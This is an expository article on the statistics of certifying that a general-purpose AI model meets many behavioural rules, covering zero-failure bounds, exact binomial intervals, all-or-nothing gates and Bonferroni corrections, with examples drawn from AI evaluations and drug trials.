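# The statistical cost of certifying many behavioral properties of a general-purpose AI model

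## What it takes to certify one behavior

Certifying a behavioral property of an AI model means concluding from a limited number of tests, with a stated probability of being wrong, that the model breaks a given rule at no more than a specified rate. Developers and outside auditors want to certify general-purpose models, which write code, answer medical questions and operate software, so many rules apply to them. Each test takes resources. The number of tests needed depends on how rarely the model may break the rule and how sure the tester wants to be, and it grows when one claim has to cover many rules. The calculation for many rules builds on the one for a single rule.

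Most people would want a model to follow the rule "does not invent a citation". A language model asked for the source of a medical claim may cite a paper that does not exist. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages from biomedical papers and asked 26 models to supply it without web search. They looked up every title in four bibliographic indexes. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the search could not find. The rate for individual models ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%.

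### Turning a behavior into a count

Before anyone can certify the rule, a tester has to turn it into a *property*, meaning one required behavior worded so that each test either passes or fails. This is hard when a response is partly right, as when the model names a real paper but makes up half its authors. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.6 supplied a real paper with a working identifier in 77.6% of its responses, but got the journal, year and authors all right in only 54.6%. A tester who counts nonexistent papers and a tester who counts any wrong detail are measuring different properties, and a model can meet one and violate the other. Refusals raise a similar problem. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the time, and its fabrication rate was 10.2% over all responses but 21.3% over the responses it answered. Either denominator is defensible, but the tester has to pick one before looking at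 the results.

A *trial* is one independent test of the model, such as one prompt and its response, or one full run of an agent. The choice of trial also changes the measured rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. The card lists four harmful results among 328 prompts, but the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Readers can calculate the rate per prompt from the card, but not the rate per response, which is the rate users encounter.

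The *failure rate* is the probability that the model violates the property on a trial drawn from a stated distribution of situations. That distribution can be very narrow. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt, where the only randomness comes from how the model samples its words. The bound applies only to that prompt. Topaz and colleagues drew on passages from ten biomedical fields and explicitly asked for every bibliographic detail, so their rates hold for roughly similar requests.

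No number of passes can show that a failure rate is zero, because a model that fails once in a billion trials will almost certainly pass every trial in any test of practical size. The tester therefore sets a *tolerance*, $t$, the highest failure rate at which the property still counts as met. A *certificate* is a statement, with a stated error probability, that the failure rate is at or below $t$. If the true rate is above $t$, the certificate is a *false certificate*. The tester also sets an *error budget*, $\delta$, the total probability of error they will accept, commonly 5%.

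### A clean record

The tester starts by assuming that the model violates the property, and rejects that assumption only if it would make the test results improbable. Statisticians call this starting assumption the null hypothesis. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the null hypothesis that a language model's failure rate exceeds the tolerance, and a tester certifies the model by rejecting it. A tester who instead assumed that the model satisfied the property, and looked for evidence against it, could run three prompts, find no failures, and certify almost any model.

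The simplest case is a test in which every trial passes. Let the unknown failure rate be $q$. One trial passes with probability $1-q$, and $n$ independent trials all pass with probability $(1-q)^n$. The tester does not know $q$ and has to guard against every value above $t$. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, state the general principle: a clean record must be improbable under every unsafe possibility, so the hardest one to exclude is the one that makes a clean record most likely. With a single property, that is a failure rate barely above the tolerance. It is therefore enough to require

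$$(1-t)^n \le \delta.$$

Taking logarithms of both sides gives $n\ln(1-t) \le \ln\delta$. Since $\ln(1-t)$ is negative, dividing by it turns the inequality round:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-t)}.$$

For a tolerance of 1%, the zero-failure rule requires 299 trials without a failure. A model that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 4.95% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure, which is below the 5% limit, while its chance of getting through 298 is just over 5%.

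| Tolerance | Clean trials needed, 5% error budget | Clean trials needed, 1% error budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Tightening the tolerance requires far more additional trials than tightening the error budget. A tolerance ten times stricter takes ten times as many trials, while an error budget five times stricter takes only about 50% more, because the number of trials depends on the logarithm of $\delta$. The number of trials soon becomes unmanageable as the tolerance tightens. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) puts the number of clean runs needed for a one-in-a-billion tolerance at about three billion.

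For the 5% column, $n$ is about $3/t$ when $t$ is small, because $\ln(1-t)$ is then very close to $-t$ and $\ln(0.05)$ is $-2.996$. So $n$ clean trials support an upper bound of about $3/n$ on the failure rate. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983, under the title *If nothing goes wrong, is everything alright?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged their fellow surgeons to use it, some of whom were claiming complication rates of zero for keyhole operations. They collected published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major injury to a blood vessel. The rule gave an upper bound on the true rate of 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series. The approximation is good above about 30 trials, and even at 20 it gives 15% where the exact answer is 14%.

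The same arithmetic applies to existing AI test sets. AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model gets through all of them without a harmful output, Kaur calculates, the 95% upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model with a true rate of 1% would produce that clean record only 0.5% of the time, so the result is strong evidence against a rate that high. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would produce it 59.4% of the time. The same clean run is nearly useless to a tester whose tolerance is stricter than that. (All this treats the 520 prompts as independent draws from the distribution the tester cares about, which is generous.)

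The 5% is the procedure's long-run error rate. A tester who applied the rule to many models just above the tolerance would wrongly certify about one in twenty. Worse models pass much less often, and one with a true failure rate of 2% would pass the 299-trial test about once in 400 attempts. But a pass does not mean that the model has a 95% probability of being within tolerance, as *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) points out when applying the same bound to false alarms from detectors of AI-written text. Calculating that probability requires a prior, an explicit statement of how likely each failure rate was before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) argues that analysts should supply one, because a deliberately cautious upper bound can backfire when someone uses it in a later prediction or decision.

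That objection seems right for one person making one decision. It is weaker when a developer and an auditor disagree about the prior, as they usually do in certification. If the test's error rate holds whatever the true failure rate is, they can agree on the test without first agreeing on a prior.

### When some trials fail

Most models fail sometimes, and the tester then needs a rule that can handle a record with failures in it. Suppose $x$ of the $n$ trials fail. The question becomes how likely it would be to see $x$ failures or fewer if the failure rate sat exactly at the tolerance. The answer is the *p-value*:

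$$\text{p-value} = \sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}\,t^k(1-t)^{n-k}.$$

Each term in the sum is the probability of exactly $k$ failures. The factor $t^k(1-t)^{n-k}$ is the probability of one particular sequence with $k$ failures, and $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of such sequences. The tester certifies the property if the p-value is at most $\delta$. This is safe if, when the null hypothesis is true, the chance of a p-value at or below any number $u$ is no greater than $u$, a condition given in *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022). With $\delta$ set to 5%, the tester then issues a false certificate at most 5% of the time.

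At a tolerance of 1%, 299 clean trials have a p-value of 0.0495. One failure among the 299 raises it to about 0.20, which is too high to certify the behavior.

A tester can also work backwards from the data and ask which failure rates remain plausible. Clopper and Pearson introduced the standard way of doing this in 1934. The upper bound, $U$, is the failure rate at which a record this good would have probability exactly $\delta$:

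$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}\,U^k(1-U)^{n-k} = \delta.$$

A computer can solve this quickly. With no failures, the sum has one term and the equation becomes $(1-U)^n = \delta$, which is the zero-failure rule. With one failure in 299 trials, $U$ is 1.58%. The tester certifies the property when $U$ is at or below the tolerance, which always gives the same decision as the p-value. The guarantee is about repeated use of the method. As Clopper and Pearson (1934) wrote in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, the prediction holds "in a specified % of the cases".

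Many published intervals also have a lower bound, so the allowed chance of error is split between the two bounds. Kaur computes a two-sided interval for the four flagged prompts out of 328 in the Claude 2 card and gets a range from 0.33% to 3.09%. A certificate needs only the upper bound, so the tester can assign the full 5% chance of error to it, which lowers the bound to about 2.8%. Nazeri and colleagues plot how the bounds change during a test. The upper bound falls gradually as trials pass and jumps up at each failure.

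Statisticians call this bound exact because its error probability never exceeds the stated level, whatever the true failure rate. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that some regulators insist on exact intervals for this reason, and that they are wider than approximate ones. For rare failures, the extra width is worth accepting. The approximate formula in most introductory textbooks takes the observed failure rate $\hat q$ and adds a margin proportional to $\sqrt{\hat q(1-\hat q)/n}$. If nothing has failed, the observed rate and the margin are both zero, so the formula would bound the failure rate at zero even after a single trial.

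### Good models that do not pass

So far the error budget has guarded against only one mistake, certifying a model that violates the property. Feng and colleagues pair it with the opposite error: withholding a certificate from a model that deserves one. The *pass probability* is the chance that a model which really meets a requirement passes the test of it. (Statisticians call this the power of the test.)

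If a model invents citations in 0.1% of trials and the tolerance is 1%, its failure rate is a tenth of what is allowed. Its chance of completing 299 trials without a failure is $0.999^{299}$, or 74%, so it would still fail the zero-failure test about 26% of the time.

The same problem occurs at other tolerances. For small rates, a model with true rate $q$ passes the zero-failure test with probability close to $\delta^{q/t}$, which depends only on the ratio of the true rate to the tolerance. A model at one tenth of the tolerance passes 74% of the time whether the tolerance is 1% or 0.01%. A model at half the tolerance passes about 22% of the time, a figure that *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) also reports for a true rate of 0.5% and a tolerance of 1%. To pass 95% of the time, a model needs a true rate of about 1/58 of the tolerance.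 The zero-failure test uses the fewest trials that can ever yield a certificate, but it often rejects models that meet the tolerance.

The solution is to run more trials and allow a few failures. The tester chooses how many failures to allow, then uses the p-value formula to find the smallest sample at which a model whose failure rate equals the tolerance would pass at most 5% of the time. For a tolerance of 1%, the required sample sizes are as follows.

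| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Pass probability, true rate 0.1% | Pass probability, true rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 46% |

The larger sample works because it widens the gap between the number of failures expected from good and bad models. In 299 trials, a model at the tolerance produces 3 failures on average and a model ten times better produces 0.3, which is too close for a cutoff to separate them well. In 628 trials, the averages are 6.3 and 0.6, and a cutoff of two failures separates them well. All four tests in the table have the same 5% limit on false certificates, so the extra trials only improve the good model's chance of passing. A developer who trusts their model should usually want to run them.

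Certifying a model close to the tolerance takes many more trials. To pass a model with a true failure rate of 0.5% about 79% of the time, the tester needs about 2,000 trials, with up to 12 failures allowed. A model exactly at the tolerance technically meets the requirement, but its chance of passing is at most 5% at any sample size, because its results are nearly indistinguishable from those of a slightly worse model. In practice, a developer who wants a certificate at 1% has to build a model with a true failure rate well below 1%.

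The tester must fix both the sample size and the number of failures allowed before starting. Suppose a tester plans 299 trials with no failures allowed, sees one failure, and continues to 473 trials because a test of that length allows one failure. A model whose failure rate equals the tolerance then has two chances to pass, and its probability of a false certificate rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Valid methods for deciding as results come in use different formulas.

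### Estimating a rate, and comparing two models

A certificate answers a yes-or-no question about one threshold. Often people want to know the failure rate itself. The usual sample-size formula for that comes from an inequality of Wassily Hoeffding's, which limits how far an average of independent results can stray from its true value. In $n$ trials, the probability that the observed failure rate falls below the true rate by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

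$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $\varepsilon$ of one percentage point and an error budget of 5%, this comes to 14,979 trials, about fifty times the 299 of the zero-failure rule. For a tenth of a point it is about 1.5 million. (To guard against errors in both directions, replace $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(2/\delta)$, which at one percentage point means 18,445 trials.)

The difference arises because Hoeffding's formula has to hold for every possible failure rate, including rates near one half, where results vary most from sample to sample. Results vary far less when the rate is near zero, and a formula that takes this into account can give a much tighter bound. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a sharper version of the inequality in their p-values. With no failures, that version reduces to $(1-t)^n$, the same expression used in the zero-failure rule. A tester who uses the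 simple formula to certify that a failure is rare may therefore plan fifty times as many trials as necessary. The simple formula is most useful when nobody knows the approximate failure rate, as with invented citations before anyone had measured them.

Comparing two models takes more trials than testing one model against a fixed tolerance. A developer may want to show that a new model fails half as often as the old one, say 0.5% of the time against 1%. Kaur calculates that detecting this difference with a pass probability of 80% and a 5% error budget takes about 3,679 prompts for each model, or 7,358 altogether. Certifying that a model with a true failure rate of 0.5% is below a fixed tolerance of 1% took about 2,000 trials at nearly the same pass probability. The comparison takes more because the tester also has to measure the old model's failure rate, which adds sampling error that a fixed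 tolerance doesn't have.

A test set that is too small to rank two models may still be large enough to certify one, though people sometimes dismiss it as too small for any purpose. None of the eight evaluation suites that Kaur examined had an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, yet seven had the 299 prompts needed to certify a rate below 1% when the model has no failures. It is also a mistake to treat a clear lead over another model as certification, because both models may fail far more often than any user would accept, as most of the models in the citation study do.

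### From one property to a list

"Does not invent a citation" is only one of the behaviors that the developer of a general-purpose model has to specify. A spam filter has perhaps two behaviors worth certifying, but a general-purpose model's developer also has to say how it should behave when instructions conflict, when a user seems to be in danger, when it doesn't know the answer, and in many other situations. Published behavior specifications contain dozens or hundreds of testable clauses. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) divide OpenAI's specification into 225 clauses and test them with 596 prompts. *SpecEval* (2025) covers specifications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with 2,360 prompts. At a tolerance of 1%, a separate clean test of each of the 225 clauses would take 67,275 trials, and each certificate would have its own 5% risk of being false.

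## Choosing what to claim about the whole list

Suppose the developer runs those 67,275 trials. What they can say afterwards depends on the claim they set out to make, because different claims go wrong in different ways and the error budget has to cover the right mistake. For a list of $m$ properties there are four common claims:

1. The model meets all $m$ properties.
2. The model meets the properties on this list, and every entry is correct.
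3. The model meets the properties on this list, and most entries are correct.
4. Averaged over all $m$ properties, the model's failure rate is low.

A company deciding whether to release a model usually needs a single verdict that every property holds, because it wants to avoid approving a model that violates even one.

Readers of a public list of guarantees rely on different entries. A hospital may care about invented citations and a bank about leaked account details. If the entry the hospital relies on is false, it does not help the hospital that the other 224 are correct. The publisher should therefore limit the *family-wise error rate*, which is the probability that at least one certificate on the list is false.

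An internal screen can use a looser standard and limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false certificates among those issued. Engineers may use the results to decide which behaviors to work on next. If one in twenty of the properties they set aside turns out to be violated, they have lost some time, and later tests may still catch the problem.

### What an average leaves out

Certifying the average failure rate takes by far the fewest trials. If the tester picks a property at random for each trial, 299 trials without a failure are enough to certify that the average is at or below 1%, however long the list is. But a model that breaks one of its 100 rules half the time and never breaks the other 99 has an average failure rate of 0.5%, so this certificate would be true of it. The model would pass all 299 trials about 22% of the time.

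Models with similar average scores can differ widely in individual categories. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Labels*, tested 11 models on harmful requests sorted under 84 safety labels. Three of the models gave unsafe answers at nearly the same overall rate, between 18.6% and 20.9%, but their rates on radiological and nuclear requests ranged from 11.6% to 26.0%. Models with similar rates in a broad category can also differ in its subcategories. The same three models were within 0.3 percentage points of each other on crime and violence, but 8.3 points apart on its animal welfare subcategory.

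These gaps are uncertain. The radiological category had the widest spread of 34, but it has only about 100 prompts, so chance could account for much of the difference. Comparisons between a model's average and its worst results have a similar problem, because the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be lower than the model's true performance. In *aiXamine* (2026), a model's best and worst categories within a safety alignment test differed by 16.8 points on average, and safety alignment was one of the more even groups of tests. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) compares each of 13 models' overall score in long conversations with its score on the two kinds of risk it handled worst. GLM-4-9B averaged 0.61 overall and −0.85 on its two weakest.

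Averaging is especially misleading when the properties are very different. For example, code can work correctly and still be insecure. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) therefore recommends counting a generated program as a success only if it passes both its functional and its security tests. It also recommends reporting the two results separately, because models with the same joint score may fail for different reasons.

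### Approving only if everything passes

An *all-or-nothing gate* approves the model only if every property passes its own test. The tester can run each test at the full 5% error limit no matter how long the list is, even though 225 tests offer 225 chances to make a mistake.

Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, worked this out for factory goods. His example was upholstery fabric, which had to meet nine standards, including breaking strength, colorfastness and flammability. He proposed testing each standard separately at the full error limit and accepting the fabric only if it passed every test. (He suspected that a rule this simple could not be new, but he had not found it in the literature.)

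The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the model violates at least one property, and let $j$ be a property that it violates. The gate cannot approve the model unless the test of property $j$ passes, so

$$P(\text{approve}) \le P(\text{test } j \text{ passes}) \le \delta.$$

The first inequality holds because a set of events cannot all happen more often than any one of them does. The second is the guarantee we already had for the test of property $j$. The argument holds for a list of any length, and the tests need not be independent. Statisticians call this the *intersection-union test* because approval requires the intersection of all the passes, while the null hypothesis is the union of all the ways the model could violate a property.

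Berger also showed that the risk of a wrong approval comes closest to $\delta$ when the model barely violates one property and meets all the others so easily that their tests almost always pass. More violations make a wrong approval less likely. If the model barely violates two properties and the tests are independent, both tests must wrongly pass, which happens at most 0.25% of the time when $\delta$ is 5%.

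Testing many hypotheses usually calls for a correction, because one success is usually enough. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, gives the example of a burn treatment that would count as effective if it either closed wounds faster or reduced scarring. Drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance of a false success on each test. The chance of at least one false success is about 5% with two independent tests and about 22% with ten.

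*CIVeX* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI agents. It describes a checker that decides whether an agent should carry out an action, given several candidate models of the action's effects. The error limit needs no correction if the checker allows the action only when every model indicates that it will do no harm, but it would need one if approval under any single model were enough.

The rule also has a version in p-values. Angelopoulos and colleagues wanted to tune a prediction system so that it met several error limits at once, such as three separate limits for software that finds objects in images. They took the largest of the separate p-values as the p-value for the whole set:

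$$p = \max(p_1, \dots, p_m).$$

The largest p-value is a valid p-value for the hypothesis that the model violates at least one limit. If the model violates limit $j$, the largest p-value can be at or below $u$ only if $p_j$ is too, and $p_j$ is that small with probability at most $u$. Approving the model when the largest p-value is at most $\delta$ is the same as requiring every test to pass at level $\delta$.

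For example, suppose a tester checks three properties at a tolerance of 1%. The first has no failures in 299 trials (p-value 0.0495), the second has no failures in 473 trials (p-value 0.009), and the third has one failure in 299 trials (p-value 0.20). The model's overall p-value is the largest of the three, 0.20, so extra trials of the first two properties cannot lower it.

### What a pass allows the tester to say

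After a full pass, the tester can quote all $m$ certificates. If any of them were false, the approval would also be wrong. The gate already limits the probability of a wrong approval to $\delta$, so the same error bound covers the complete list.

A partial pass gives no such protection. Suppose a model is just above the tolerance on 20 of 100 properties, and the tests are independent, at 5% each. The gate will almost certainly reject this model, but if the tester then publishes certificates for the properties that passed, there is a 64% chance that at least one is false. Dropping the failed properties and calling the rest a full pass carries the same risk. A tester who may want to publish a partial list needs to plan for stricter individual tests, for example by using the Bonferroni correction, which divides $\delta$ by $m$.

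A full pass also does not establish any bound tighter than the tolerances. Choosing the properties with the cleanest records after seeing the results, and advertising tighter bounds for them, can produce false claims. Suppose a model fails 0.11% of the time on each of 100 properties. With 3,000 trials per property and a tolerance of 1%, it will almost certainly pass the gate, and about four of the properties will show no failures by chance. Each of those clean records, taken alone, supports a bound of 0.1%, which is below the true rate. The gate's guarantee does not cover these false bounds, because it concerns only wrong approvals and this approval was correct.

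### Good models pay for a long list

A longer list still makes a model that deserves approval more likely to be rejected, because it has to pass every test. The model with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes one 299-trial test that allows no failures 74% of the time, but its chance of passing 100 independent tests of that kind is $0.7415^{100}$, or about one in ten trillion.

Allowing a few failures in a larger sample solves this, as it does for one property. In the following table, each test still has a 5% limit on false certificates, the tolerance is 1%, and the model's true failure rate is 0.1% on every property.

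| Failures allowed per property | Trials per property | Chance of passing one test | Chance of passing all 100 | Total trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74.1% | about 1 in 10 trillion | 29,900 |
| 1 | 473 | 91.8% | 0.02% | 47,300 |
| 2 | 628 | 97.4% | 7% | 62,800 |
| 3 | 773 | 99.2% | 45% | 77,300 |
| 4 | 913 | 99.75% | 78% | 91,300 |
| 5 | 1,049 | 99.92% | 93% | 104,900 |

To pass all 100 tests 90% of the time, a model needs about a 99.9% chance of passing each one, which takes 1,049 trials per property with at most five failures allowed. A single property needed 473 trials for a similar chance of passing, so requiring the model to pass all 100 tests slightly more than doubles the trials per property. That number rises slowly as more properties are added. For 1,000 properties, 1,312 trials each, with up to seven failures allowed, again give this model about a 93% chance of passing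 every test.

These figures assume that the tests are independent, but real properties often overlap. A model that invents citations, for example, may also invent quotations. The assumption matters a great deal in the first row, where the model would pass the whole list 74% of the time if it always passed or failed all 100 tests together. It hardly matters in the last row. The model fails each test there 0.075% of the time, so its chance of failing at least one of the 100 cannot exceed the sum of those chances, 7.5%. The model therefore passes the whole list at least 92.5% of the time, however the properties are related.

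A bigger worry is that the failure rates won't all be equally low. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% on all 100 properties has a 93% chance of passing the 1,049-trial gate. If the rate on just one property is 0.5%, that chance drops to about 53%, even though the model still meets every tolerance. If the rate is 0.5% on all 100, the model needs roughly 6,500 trials per property to have a 90% chance of passing. A developer should therefore estimate the failure rates in a separate pilot run before fixing the sample sizes, and give the weaker properties larger samples.

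A cleverer approval rule probably won't avoid this problem. Berger cites a 1952 theorem by Lehmann showing that, under certain conditions, the all-or-nothing rule gives good products the highest chance of passing among rules that use no randomization and never turn an approval into a rejection when the record improves. The remaining options are to collect more data, improve the model, or make approval depend on fewer properties.

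*The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (Cieślak and Czyżewski, 2026) studies an audit problem with a similar cost. A vendor claims that a classifier, which may decline to answer uncertain cases, can meet an accuracy standard under at least one setting from a fixed menu. To refute this, an auditor must show that every setting fails. The auditor needs no correction for the size of the menu, but the number of samples needed to refute a false claim grows roughly in proportion to the number of separate score ranges that a setting can combine. For large menus and small accuracy gaps, no valid audit can use far fewer samples.

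### How drug regulators handle the same problem

Drug regulators have used this kind of gate for years. For some diseases, they count a drug as effective only if it improves each of several important features, and the measures of those features are called *co-primary endpoints*. For an acute migraine treatment, the FDA suggests requiring improvement in both the share of patients free of pain after two hours and the share free of their most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea or sensitivity to light. A combination vaccine has to work against each disease it covers. *Blinded versus unblinded estimation of a correlation coefficient* lists Alzheimer's disease, depression and multiple sclerosis among the conditions for which regulators have required success on more than one endpoint. *The impact of allocation bias on test decisions in clinical trials* explains that this "all-or-none" rule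 tests each endpoint at the full error limit, as Berger's rule does.

Requiring success on even two endpoints lowers a trial's chance of passing. If the trial has an 80% chance of success on each and the two are independent, its chance of success on both is 64%. The FDA recommends enlarging the trial until each endpoint has about a 90% chance of success. *Which endpoints should be applied in interventional trials?* gives a typical case in which a trial needs 64 patients per group with one endpoint and 83 with two co-primary endpoints.

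Some people have proposed relaxing the error limit on each endpoint instead, for example from 5% to 6% or 7%. The FDA rejects this because every endpoint in the set is supposed to be essential, and a looser limit weakens the evidence for each one. The objection is stronger for a long list of model behaviors, where testers have more reason to loosen the limits. A tester who raised each limit from 5% to 20% would need only 161 clean trials per property instead of 299. But a model that barely violated one important rule and easily met the rest could then be approved about one time in five.

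The guidance also advises care with more than two co-primary endpoints. That number doesn't apply to AI, since a prompt costs far less than a patient, but care is needed for the same reason, which is that any property in the gate can block the release. The gate should therefore contain only properties that the developer would delay a release over. If it includes a minor rule about tone, a good model may fail because of that rule.

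Drug trials can also combine several outcomes into one, such as the first heart attack, stroke or death. This is useful when each event is rare, but it has some of the weaknesses of an average. In RENAAL, a kidney drug trial, 52% of the combined events were a doubling in the blood level of a substance that indicates kidney damage, and only 29% were deaths. A drug could improve a combined result like this while making a more serious outcome worse, so the FDA wants trial reports to give each component's results too.

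### Matching the claim to the purpose

The tester may use the same test results for several purposes, but has to choose the claim before seeing them. A developer who will publish guarantees only if every property passes can also use the gate for a public list, but one who wants to publish guarantees for whichever properties pass needs the stricter tests in the second row.

| Purpose | Claim | Error to limit | How to test |
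|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to release a model | The model meets every property | Approving a model that violates at least one property | Test each property at the full $\delta$ and approve only if all pass |
| Publish guarantees that people rely on separately | Every certificate on the list is correct | Issuing even one false certificate | Test each property at a stricter level than $\delta$ |
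| Screen behaviors for further work | Most certificates on the list are correct | A high expected share of false certificates | Set the cutoff using all the p-values together |
| Track overall progress | The average failure rate is low | Understating the average | Pool trials from all the properties |

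## Certifying every property at once with a union bound

A tester who wants to publish certificates for whichever properties pass can use the union bound to work out how strict each test must be. Without a stricter limit, ten independent tests that each have a 5% chance of a false result have about a 40% chance of producing at least one, as *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) calculates.

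### From the inequality to the rule

The probability that at least one of two events happens is the sum of their probabilities, minus the probability that both happen. The subtraction can only lower the total, so the sum is an upper limit. The same holds for any number of events, and this is the *union bound*:

$$P(A_1 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } A_m) \le P(A_1) + \dots + P(A_m).$$

Let $A_j$ be the event that the tester issues a false certificate for property $j$. The family-wise error rate is the probability that at least one $A_j$ occurs, and by the union bound it is at most $\sum_{j=1}^m P(A_j)$. If each of the $m$ tests has an error limit of $\delta/m$, this sum is at most $m \times \delta/m = \delta$. Testing every property at $\delta/m$ is the *Bonferroni correction*. For 100 properties and a total error limit of 5%, each test has a limit of 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

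The guarantee holds no matter which properties the model violates. Dudoit, Shaffer and Boldrick (2003), in *Multiple Hypothesis Testing in Microarray Experiments*, set out the proof for studies that measure thousands of genes at once. They distinguish this guarantee from a weaker one that holds only when every null hypothesis is true. Here, the weaker guarantee would cover only a model that violates every property on the list, which is unlikely to be the case that worries a publisher.

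The tests don't have to be independent, because the sum on the right side of the union bound is the same either way. Their shares of $\delta$ can differ, as long as they total at most $\delta$.

The sum is also the expected number of false certificates. A tester who applied the correction to 100 models would therefore expect at most five false certificates across the 100 published lists. This is a stronger guarantee than expecting at most five lists with errors, since one list could contain many errors.

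### How many trials each property needs

In a test with no failures, the tester now needs $(1-t)^n \le \delta/m$ instead of $(1-t)^n \le \delta$. Taking logarithms as before gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(m/\delta)}{-\ln(1-t)}.$$

For a tolerance of 1% and an error budget of 5%:

| Properties | Error limit per test | Clean trials per property | Total, if each property has its own trials |
|---|---|---|---|
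| 1 | 5% | 299 | 299 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 528 | 5,280 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 757 | 75,700 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 986 | 986,000 |

The number of trials needed per property grows only with the logarithm of the number of properties, so making the list ten times longer adds about 229 trials per property, whether it grows from 1 to 10 or from 100 to 1,000. *RUBRICWORLD* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example from a system that edits an AI grader's instructions and checks each edit before accepting it. At a tolerance of 8%, a test with no failures needs 53 cases when the error budget is split across four claims and 72 when it is split across twenty.

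The total grows much faster, mostly because each property needs its own test. Even without the correction, 100 separate clean tests would take 29,900 trials, a hundred times as many as one test. The correction multiplies that total by about 2.5. For the 225 clauses of OpenAI's specification, it raises the total from 67,275 trials to 188,325.

The number of clean trials needed per property depends far more on the tolerance than on the length of the list. At a tolerance of 1%, going from one property to 1,000 raises that number from 299 to 986. Tightening the tolerance on a single property from 1% to 0.1% raises it from 299 to 2,995. At a tolerance of 1%, the list would need about 590 billion properties before each one required 2,995 trials.

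These tests still allow no failures, and they reject good models even more often than before. A model that fails 0.1% of the time gets through 757 trials without a failure only 47% of the time. As with a single property, the solution is to run more trials and allow a few failures. The following figures are for a list of 100 properties, with each test at the 0.05% limit and a tolerance of 1%.

| Failures allowed | Trials per property | Pass probability, true rate 0.1% |
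|---|---|---|
| 0 | 757 | 47% |
| 1 | 996 | 74% |
| 2 | 1,201 | 88% |
| 3 | 1,388 | 95% |

A developer who wants this model to earn about 95 of the 100 certificates should therefore plan for 138,800 trials, not 75,700.

### Spending a fixed number of trials

Many testers have a fixed number of trials, so the more properties they test, the looser the bound on each one's failure rate. Suppose a tester divides 10,000 trials equally among the properties and sees no failures. The table gives the upper bound on each property's failure rate, first at the uncorrected 5% level and then with the Bonferroni correction.

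| Properties | Trials for each | Upper bound, uncorrected | Upper bound, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.53% |
| 100 | 100 | 3.0% | 7.3% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 26% | 63% |

If a model passes all 10,000 trials, split evenly across 100 properties, we can certify only that it breaks each rule at most about 7.3% of the time. Having just 100 trials per property raises the bound about 100 times, from 0.03% to 3.0%, and the union bound correction raises it about another 2.4 times, to 7.3%.

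With 95% confidence, all the bounds calculated this way hold at once, so the tester may quote any of them, including the ones that look best. The tester could not do this under the all-or-nothing gate. A model that fails 0.11% of the time could get through 3,000 trials without a failure, and the resulting bound of 0.1% would be false. At the corrected level for 100 properties, the same record gives a bound of 0.25%, which is above the true failure rate.

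### Scoring one trial for many properties

The totals so far assume that each property has its own trials. If the tester can score every response for all 100 properties, 757 trials are enough for the whole list. Using 10,000 trials this way would certify about 0.08% for every property, compared with 7.3% when the trials are divided among the properties.

This works because the union bound doesn't require the tests of different properties to be independent. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which considers software agents that have to meet several objectives, divides the error budget among the objectives and notes that the simulated runs used for one need not be independent of those used for another. The trials counted for any one property still have to be independent of each other. The error limit per test stays at $\delta/m$ because it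 depends on the number of claims, not the number of trials.

Even with sharing, a person or, more likely, another model still has to make 75,700 pass-or-fail judgments. For short responses, that may take less work than running 75,700 separate tests.

The larger difficulty is that many behaviors rarely come up. A response to a request for a cake recipe can show whether the model is polite, but not how it treats a user who seems to be in danger. If such users appear in one conversation out of 200, a tester would need to sample about 151,400 ordinary conversations to see 757 of them.

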